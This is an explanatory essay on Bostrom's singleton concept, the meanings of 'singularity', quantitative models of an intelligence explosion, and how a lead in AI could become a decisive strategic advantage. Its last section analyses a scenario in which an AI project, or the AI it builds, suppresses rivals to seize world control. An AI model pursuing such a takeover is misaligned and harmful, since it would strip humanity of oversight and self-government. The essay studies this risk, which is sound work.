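# The singleton: what it would require, and how it differs from an intelligence explosion

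## What a singleton is, and what a singularity is

In writing about the long-term future, a *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). *Singularity* is an older and looser word. Writers on technology use it to mean several things, including an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems until their capability far exceeds the human level. The two ideas often appear together because an AI that came out of such a loop far ahead of everyone else is an obvious candidate for a singleton's highest decision-making agency.

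Discussions of the singleton and the singularity both use two terms for levels of machine ability. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book, defines a *superintelligence* as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. Both terms describe ability, not power. A superintelligence without access to networks, factories or armies would govern nothing, and whether it could persuade or trick people into giving it access is a separate question.

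### The conditions for a singleton

Bostrom wrote his note in 2005, and a philosophy journal published it the next year. In his definition, the agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. He says that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, but that a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were within reach.

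That comes to four questions which a reader can put to any world order, real or imagined:

1. Does one agency make the decisions at the highest level, with no equal beside it?
2. Is every independent power out of reach?
3. Can the agency stop threats to its position, whether from rebels inside or rivals outside?
4. Does it control the main features of its domain, for instance who pays tax and who holds which land?

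An agency is a singleton only if the answer to all of these questions is yes. The question about threats is whether the agency could prevent them, so a lack of past threats is poor evidence that it could. For example, a chief who rules all of a remote island and has never seen a foreign ship might look like the head of a very small singleton. If a warship then arrived, it would show that he never had the power to keep it away.

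The conditions also differ in strictness. The agency must be able to prevent "any" threat, which no government on record has managed, but it needs control only over "major features", which leaves most of life alone. An agency could therefore be unbeatable and still do very little, which affects what Bostrom is willing to count as a singleton.

### What counts as an agency

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include two forms of government, a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would also qualify, provided that no other entity was strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. So would a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. In these examples, the agency is easy to identify as a parliament, a person or a machine.

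If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who held them would together be the agency. A single moral code that enforces itself could also qualify. If its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders, then once enough people follow it and can check on one another, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join. Bostrom also requires the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. A universal rule against lying would presumably fall short, since people who never lie can still fight a war. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, summarizes the underlying idea as humanity having to behave roughly like one coherent agent.

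This sense of the word is very broad, which creates a problem. The moral code comes with a mechanism for dealing with defectors, but Bostrom describes none for shared values. His note does not settle whether anything would bring back a culture that drifted away from the consensus a thousand years later. A world of like-minded but independent societies, however peaceful, would fail the question about threats unless the shared values included a readiness to act against such a culture, which would be a form of enforcement, or ran so deep that no culture ever drifted.

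A singleton can also contain much variety. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, where a great many people pursue their own goals, and he says the inhabitants or their elected representatives might set the goals of the whole. A superintelligent machine in charge of the world could be almost undetectable in daily life. It might guarantee security, handle a few other minimal tasks of government and leave the rest to others. If diversity served its goals, it might deliberately increase the diversity inside its domain, using methods such as evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the ones that do well. Some singletons would be vast, rigid and unimaginative bureaucracies that keep adding to their own powers, but Bostrom warns against picturing all of them that way.

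Singletons can take many forms, but by definition nothing inside one may grow strong enough to displace the agency at the top. The definition sets no other limits, so a singleton need not have any surviving inhabitants. *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, includes the case of a singleton that destroys civilisation when it comes to power. World government in the ordinary sense is thus one type of singleton among many, and the term doesn't imply that any of them would be good or bad.

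### The wording of 2014

*Superintelligence* defines a singleton more briefly, as a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. Bostrom adds an alien overlord to the list of examples and now says that the defining characteristic is simply some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems.

In a coordination problem, parties who each act sensibly on their own end up worse off than if they had acted together. An arms race is the standard case. Each side arms because the other does, and both end up poorer and in more danger. Bostrom's 2005 list also includes a race to colonise space that uses up resources everyone might have shared, an outcome the economist Robin Hanson had modelled for a world without a singleton. Two other items are extreme inequality after one group gains a decisive technological advantage, and evolutionary pressure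 that pushes a population towards a dreadful future no one chose.

In 2005, the ability to solve such problems was the one essential property that all singletons shared, and it followed from the rest of the definition. By 2014, that ability had become the test for whether something was a singleton.

The earlier definition nearly implies the later one. An agency that can stop any rival can stop an arms race, for example, because an arms race needs rivals. It is less clear that the later definition implies the earlier one. A hundred sovereign states that keep their armies but settle every major global problem by negotiation, year after year, might meet the later definition. Whether they meet the earlier one depends on what the other ninety-nine could do about a state that withdrew. Bostrom narrows this gap by requiring the global norms among his 2014 examples to include effective provisions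 for their own enforcement. The 2005 conditions are better for judging actual cases because anyone can find out who collects the taxes and commands the troops, whereas deciding whether an arrangement can solve *all* major coordination problems means making a judgement about crises that have not happened yet.

### Empires and the United Nations

No empire has met the conditions. The British Empire, at its height around 1920, held roughly a quarter of the world's land and people. It had one sovereign, and officials who answered to London set the taxes and drew the borders in many territories, although dominions such as Canada and Australia already taxed themselves. But the United States, France and Japan were independent and within reach, which alone rules it out. The empire also failed to contain internal threats, as most of Ireland left in 1922 and India left in 1947.

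The Mongol Empire of the thirteenth century, the largest continuous land empire in history, failed on both counts within a generation or two. The Mamluks of Egypt beat a Mongol army in 1260, two invasions of Japan failed, and civil war among the heirs of Genghis Khan split the empire into rival khanates. Rome never subdued the Parthians or the Persians who followed them. It also paid high prices for silk because it could not learn how to make it, as China kept the method secret.

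No ancient empire in the Americas or Eurasia was a singleton, even under the proviso about distance. The two landmasses were, for practical purposes, out of contact before Columbus, so each could in principle have had its own singleton. But the Incas had unconquered peoples on their frontiers, as did the Romans and the Chinese.

Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the modern study of international relations, argued in *Politics Among Nations* (fourth edition, 1967) that the great empires of the past failed because they lacked the weapons, transport and communications to finish conquering their world and keep it conquered. In terms of the four questions, they could not control every power within reach or put down every later challenge. He thought modern technology had removed the barriers of distance and climate, leaving no technological obstacle to a worldwide empire.

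The explanation works well for Rome but less well for the present, because no world empire has appeared in the nearly sixty years since that edition. Several states have the missiles, aircraft and radio networks that would let one state reach the whole world, and each can use them to resist the others, so none gains supremacy from them. A state that wanted to rule the world would need a lead over the others, however advanced technology in general became.

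The United Nations has much wider reach than any empire, since its 193 member states contain nearly all populated territory, but it falls short of empires in every other respect. Its members are sovereign governments that no higher authority can simply overrule, and five of them hold a veto in the Security Council, which can order sanctions or the use of force. It has no troops except those that members lend, and it cannot redraw a border against the will of a strong state. It levies no taxes and relies on contributions from governments, some of which pay late.

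Bostrom classes the League of Nations and the UN as the two most ambitious attempts yet at limited forms of world government. His 2014 book gives some idea of how far the UN is from being a singleton by describing a version with no veto, a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and a mandate to take all necessary steps to stop any country from building its own. The world today is *multipolar*, meaning it has several independent powers at the top level, none of which can control the rest.

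### The singleton hypothesis

The *singleton hypothesis* is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. That life could be human, or it could be machines or enhanced descendants that people leave behind. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than false.

Bostrom's historical argument extrapolates from a trend. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have now added multinational organisations and regional alliances. If the scale of social organisation keeps growing, the result will be a single organisation for everyone. This is only suggestive, because a trend can stop one step short of its limit, and other measures show the opposite trend. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has almost four times as many now, mainly because empires broke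 up. Bostrom notes that better surveillance and lie detection would help a singleton to form, while wider use of cryptography would hinder the kinds that depend on strong central control. Because the hypothesis is only that a singleton will form eventually, a thousand more years of rival states would not refute it.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not include how it comes into being. He mentions a breakthrough in AI as one route and growing public support after a terrible war as another.

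### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has a longer and messier history than "singleton". In mathematics and physics, it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or a theory stops giving usable answers. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history, without referring to a superhuman mind. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

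The idea of a superhuman mind comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his reasoning does not depend on it. The modern form of his idea, the *singularity hypothesis*, is the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen and will quickly produce superintelligence.

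Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the word "singularity" famous. Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applies it to the creation of intelligence greater than human, whether in a computer, in a network together with its users, through close links between people and machines, or by improving the brain biologically. He called this event "a point where our models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers had already found that the more carefully they extrapolated, the sooner they came up against "an opaque wall across the future". His claim is that people cannot predict what minds much better than their own will do, and so cannot forecast what happens after such minds appear.

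A third meaning, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is *accelerating change*. On this view, many technologies improve along smooth exponential curves, and we can predict the future by extending them. LessWrong's entry on the singularity lists the usual examples, including Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. According to the entry, Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045.

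Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained that people constantly confuse these meanings. He gave each of the three schools a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims support one another: technological change speeds up, minds better than human ones would make the future very strange, and minds that can improve minds would create a feedback loop. But the strong claims contradict one another. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 is forecasting a future that nobody can forecast if Vinge's strong claim is right. They are also assuming a steady pace of progress, whereas under the strong version of Good's argument progress would jump to the speed of electronics.

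The sorting is useful, but the writers don't fit it neatly. Vinge in particular belongs in two categories, because he quoted Good's passage with approval, credited him with capturing "the essence of the runaway", and expected superhuman minds to create still better ones on ever shorter time scales. Yudkowsky's statement that Vinge coined the word also needs qualifying, since Vinge himself included the story about von Neumann in his essay.

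### A distribution of power and a process of growth

Good's sense of "singularity", an intelligence explosion, is the one that matters for the comparison with a singleton. Neither term appears in the definition of the other. A singleton is a distribution of power, so an observer could in principle tell whether one exists on a given day by asking who could stop whom. An intelligence explosion is a process of growth in capability. Identifying one would require measurements over time, to see whether each generation of machines was helping to build a better one and how fast capability was improving.

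A singleton and an intelligence explosion can therefore each occur without the other. A world republic that every nation joined by treaty, and that could enforce the treaty, would be a singleton even if computers had never been built. If machines in a dozen rival countries were all rapidly redesigning themselves, but the countries stayed roughly equal in power, there would be an intelligence explosion but no singleton. The LessWrong entry lists an AGI that has undergone an intelligence explosion and a world government with surveillance and mind control as separate ways a singleton could arise.

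The order of events could matter too. Vinge argued that if the singularity is possible, no one can prevent it, because the military and economic advantages of automation are so great that a government that forbids the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. This argument assumes that there are rivals, which a singleton would not have. A singleton that formed early enough could, if it chose, prevent an intelligence explosion.

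## How an intelligence explosion would work

An intelligence explosion requires many rounds of a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) divides this loop into two parts. As AI systems improve at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, meaning the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. The larger workforce then builds better AI, which enlarges the workforce further. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research.

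In one round at such a company, thousands of copies of an AI system that codes as well as the company's engineers might look for ways to train or run AI models with less computing power. If they find a way to run a model with less, the company can run more copies on the same chips. If they find a way to train one with less, the company can train a more capable successor on the same budget. The company then puts the new model to work on research, and the next round begins. These rounds can be much faster than rounds that depend on better hardware, because no one has to build a chip factory first.

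The workforce of AI researchers could become very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word). They treat 500,000 tokens as a researcher's working day, because models used about that many in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. The chips could therefore run 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of about ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. The headcount may also be misleading, because Chan and colleagues point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers might be no substitute for one genius.

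People disagree about how much acceleration counts as an "explosion". Chan and colleagues use the word for AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time, which hardly anyone expects to happen literally. They use *self-sustaining acceleration* for progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

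### Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

Good argued that because an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument has a gap, because the premise does not fix how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Each machine could be better than the last while the gains shrink towards zero. Gains of 10 per cent, then 1 per cent, then 0.1 per cent, and so on for ever, add up to little more than 11 per cent.

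The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out in steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In outline, his premises are:

1. Before long, there will be AI of at least human-level intelligence.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI above the human level.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligent AI, which he takes to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

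Each premise has the proviso that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines.

The explosion happens in the step from AI above the human level to superintelligence. Chalmers supports that step with the *proportionality thesis* that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the gains compound, and after 73 rounds intelligence has grown a thousandfold. As evidence, Chalmers says that Alan Turing differed only slightly from an average person in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

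Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds Chalmers's evidence far too weak. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when no one had yet made the easy discoveries, so his case does not show whether the thesis would still hold after dozens of rounds. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability differ. These objections succeed against Chalmers's evidence, but they do not show that the thesis is false.

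Bostrom's account in *Superintelligence* separates the effort that goes into improving AI from the difficulty of improving it:

**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

*Optimization power* is the quality-weighted design effort that people and machines apply to making the system more intelligent. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit at its current stage. The equation is close to a definition, so it can hardly be false. The important question is how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

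Suppose the system does all its own design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. In one of Bostrom's worked examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

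Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Once engineers had copied one human brain into a computer, for example, they could simplify the copy to make it run faster, and an AI that had learned from a small database could then learn from the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible and could come quickly. But he objects that they are one-off improvements, while Bostrom's argument requires recalcitrance to stay low for a long time.

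### Returns to research

Economists who study innovation have a way to put numbers on this. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, the speed of software progress depends on how good the software already is and on how much research labour goes into it:

**speed of progress = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the effective research workforce. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce helps when everyone works at the same time. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. If AI does all the research and better software enlarges the workforce in proportion, progress speeds up only if λ is larger than β.

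The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, written *r*. Roughly, it is the number of times software quality doubles when the research workforce doubles once. There are three cases, here with β set to 1 and a first doubling of software quality that takes a year:

- If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up. At *r* = 2, the doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on.
- If *r* is exactly 1, progress holds steady, and every doubling takes 12 months.
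- If *r* is below 1, progress fizzles. At *r* = 0.5, the doublings take 12 months, 17 months, 24 months and so on.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r*, based on historical data, were between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Averaged over the fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues put the first doubling at 4.5 months, the current doubling time for training efficiency. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as now. This holds only if AI does all the research, *r* stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

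The estimates of *r* are uncertain. Two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. The data come from years in which computing power was also growing very fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training run, which would make *r* too low.

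The value of λ is another reason for caution. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make discovery 2.6 times as fast, but growth economists usually assume that it would less than double the pace because some work is duplicated. If λ were capped at 1 and β left unchanged, *r* would be 0.99, just below the threshold. Refitting the data with the cap would probably change β too, so 0.99 is not a better estimate. Still, a forecast of a tenfold acceleration should not depend on such an implausible value of λ.

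### Generation time

In the model of returns, progress is continuous, but a real loop runs in separate rounds. *Generation time* is the length of one round, from an AI system to the successor it helps build. It determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date before which the curve rises past every finite level.

If the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds last 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. Their total never exceeds 24 months, so an unlimited number of rounds fits into two years. If every round takes 12 months, only two fit, however large the improvement in each. The table gives the number of rounds completed on these two schedules and on a third, where the length of each round halves until it reaches a minimum of one month.

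| Time elapsed | Rounds halve without limit | Rounds halve to a one-month minimum | Every round takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 months | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 23¼ months | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 24 months | unlimited | 5 | 2 |
| 36 months | – | 17 | 3 |

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves the general rule. Growth is *singular* (has a vertical asymptote) if and only if all the rounds together take a finite amount of time and their gains add up to more than any finite amount. If each round takes half as long as the one before, a fixed gain per round is enough for singular growth.

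If every round of improvement takes the same length of time, no finite gain per round can make capability infinite by a finite date. Suppose each round increases capability by the square of its current value. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, but it remains finite after every round. The equivalent equation for smooth growth does reach infinity on a finite date, which is called singular growth. Ord concludes that models of smooth growth make singular growth look easier to achieve than it is.

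Even if rounds keep getting shorter, there may be no date by which infinitely many are complete. Suppose the *n*th round takes 12 months divided by *n*, so the first four last 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. The rounds shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. Ten rounds take 35 months, and a thousand take about seven and a half years.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems then take over the research that keeps it doubling. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers are too, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Computing speed would become infinite after four years. Ord notes that in reality, faster thinking would do little to shorten the time it takes to produce a new generation of chips.

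Ord thinks there is very probably a minimum time that a round of improvement can take. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better main training run takes months. Some rounds take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software that surrounds it and gives it tools, but Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same. If each round multiplied capability by a fixed factor, growth would speed up while the rounds were getting shorter, continue as a fast exponential once they reached the minimum time, and level off as improvements ran out.

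A minimum generation time would rule out singular growth, but progress could still be fast. With a one-month minimum, a system that doubled its capability each generation would improve about 4,000-fold a year once it reached that minimum. Ord says that a constant tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into each year, could be dangerous.

Generation time could also slow the progress that Chan and colleagues forecast, as they acknowledge. In their forecast, software quality would be doubling about every two weeks by the time progress was ten times as fast as now. But the training runs of leading AI models can take three months or more. For progress to match the forecast, each new run would have to deliver nearly seven doublings, roughly a 100-fold improvement, unless developers could improve the same model repeatedly between runs or make the runs much shorter. Developers already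 improve models between runs, but no one knows how far that can go.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with a different model. In this model, a loop amplifies improvements if the help AI gives to later research outweighs the growing difficulty of that research. Extra money and researchers speed up such a loop only to a point, beyond which improvements can't build on each other any faster unless the development cycle gets shorter.

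### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines could approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is predicted to follow. His first objection is that anyone who predicts exponential or faster growth over many orders of magnitude is making an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. A 1960 paper calculated that world population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept growing as it had been, but the UN projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

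Thorstad's main empirical objection is that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research in the United States produced more than forty approved drugs, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AIs doing research would face it too.

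The reply is that *r* already accounts for diminishing returns, since β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. Chips kept improving at about the same rate through the eighteenfold fall because companies added more labour and money. They had to hire that labour, whereas in a software loop each improvement supplies more of it. Diminishing returns therefore stop the acceleration only if the automated workforce grows too slowly to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

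The reply works only while *r* stays above 1, and Thorstad's objection still has force on that point. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because of physical limits if nothing else, and no one knows how much progress would come first. Burtsev's model can produce a burst of acceleration that ends when research becomes too difficult, though a new scientific idea could extend it. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also expect growth to slow long before a singularity, and say that the timing for AI research is unknown.

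Thorstad's other main objection concerns bottlenecks. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit, but not the last tenth, the whole process would become at most ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar effect inside AI training. If a system needs two procedures that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, even a perfect improvement just halves the total computing power needed.

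Chan and colleagues look for evidence on four possible obstacles besides diminishing returns:

- **Computing power.** Researchers have to test their ideas. If the tests must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. If small tests are a good enough guide to large systems, it still could. No one yet knows which is right.
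- **Data.** The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers quickly, but in biology the check may be a slow and expensive experiment.
- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** In one economic model, automation that advances quickly enough overcomes them, but there is no good data on which tasks they would be.
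- **Processes that take a fixed amount of time.** Training runs are the most important, and there is no direct evidence about how much they would slow things down.

On this evidence, bottlenecks are a strong objection to a thousandfold or millionfold acceleration, but a much weaker one to an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. Thorstad's own example allows up to a tenfold speed-up, which would be enough to fit a decade of progress into a year.

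Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and Go, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in players' ratings. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so each equal rise in rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor. The same progress is therefore linear in ratings and exponential in odds. This problem also affects the claim that intelligence will grow exponentially, which has no definite meaning without an agreed scale for intelligence.

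### Whether AI is already speeding up AI progress

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, try to measure whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself today. Their condition multiplies three quantities, each of which is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another:

**(effect of research effort on algorithms) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1**

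"Algorithms" here means *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. If the product is above 1, each improvement in the algorithms leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates without extra people or chips. If it is below 1, the effect fades.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Historical data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score, and that doubling research effort has roughly doubled efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore come close to doubling research effort. They estimate that the threshold is about a 15 per cent increase in research productivity for each extra point.

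They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, but in a more recent survey Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The authors think even 9 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

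That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. The threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but the paper also lists a newer estimate of a tenfold annual gain. Using that estimate in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the loop would then already be self-sustaining at the survey's fourfold productivity gain. But the true productivity gain may be smaller. A wider survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives a range with twofold at the top. At twofold, the figure of 9 would fall to about 4 per cent a point, and the loop would fall short of either threshold.

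Chan and colleagues, who cite this work, agree that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. They report Anthropic's figures on its own research. AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

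These figures are evidence that companies are automating their research, but not that this has accelerated AI progress. A company can have AI write most of its code and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish. There are signs that progress has become faster. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. That length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. However, companies have also been spending far more on chips and researchers over the same period, and in Burtsev's model, such spending can produce rapid progress even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

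In 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that AI progress, measured by the growth of effective computing power, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predictions, said 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the paper with Chan, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a system might be able to build its successor but no faster than people do.

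Better data would now resolve more uncertainty than better theory. To estimate the strength of the loop, economists need to know how AI companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the last of these.

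## How a technological lead could become control of the world

An intelligence explosion would give someone very capable machines, but a singleton requires an agency that no rival can resist. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how the first could lead to the second. An AI project gets ahead of its competitors, and its lead grows into a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. The project, or the AI it has built, then uses that advantage to suppress its competitors and form a singleton.

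The route has four conditions, and several powers remain if any of them fails:

1. One project gets well ahead of all the others.
2. Its lead in AI gives it enough power to overcome everyone else.
3. Whoever controls that power decides to use it.
4. The attempt succeeds and leaves a single agency in charge.

The whole chain can be unlikely even if each condition is likely. If each of the four conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 6 per cent. No one has reliable figures for any of the conditions, so these percentages are only illustrative.

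Some later writers define a decisive strategic advantage more strictly than Bostrom does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a leading state could reassure other countries, defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Under Bostrom's definition, a state could have a decisive advantage for a year, not use it, and then lose it.

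### What a three-month lead is worth

How far ahead a project is depends on how fast the technology is improving as well as on its lead in time. If two projects follow the same curve and capability doubles at a steady rate, then:

**leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)**

For a lead of three months, the formula gives these results:

| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
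|---|---|---|
| Four months | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| One month | 3 | 8 times |
| Two weeks | 6.5 | about 90 times |
| One week | 13 | about 8,000 times |

A follower with more chips or better engineers might catch up at the slowest of these rates, but at the fastest it would be too far behind to do so. The two-week rate roughly matches Chan and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold acceleration.

The formula assumes a steady doubling time, so the leader stays ahead by the same factor. In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time would shrink and the factor would grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this with a curve of the form e^(tⁿ), where *t* is time and *n* is greater than 1. If *n* is 2 and *t* is in years, a group with a three-month lead is ahead by a factor of 1.8 when the follower is one year along the curve, 8 at four years and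 about 160 at ten.

Bostrom makes the same point with a one-year example. Suppose a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to the *crossover*, the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it. It takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If a second project reaches human-level AI six months after the first, the leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though both projects would be improving for six months of that year.

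But the follower later speeds up too. In Bostrom's example, it reaches strong superintelligence six months after the leader. If the leader has run into a limit by then, the two are level. With capability doubling every week, a project 8,000 times ahead would lose its entire advantage in three months if it stopped improving and its follower did not. A large lead in capability therefore gives the leader a limited time to act, which it can extend only by continuing to improve quickly or by stopping the follower.

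### Lags in earlier technology races

To judge what lead is realistic, Bostrom looks at six military or prestige technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop. The last column below, calculated from his figures with the formula, gives the advantage an AI project with the same lead would have if capability doubled every four months.

| Technology | First | Approximate lead | Equivalent advantage in AI |
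|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months | 4,900 times |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months | 512 times |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months | 2 times |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month | 1.2 times |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months | 2 times |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 months | 33,000 times |

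Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. He compares them with possible lengths of the *takeoff*, the transition from human-level to strongly superhuman AI. If the takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began. If it lasted many years or decades, several projects would probably go through it together. A takeoff of intermediate length could have either outcome.

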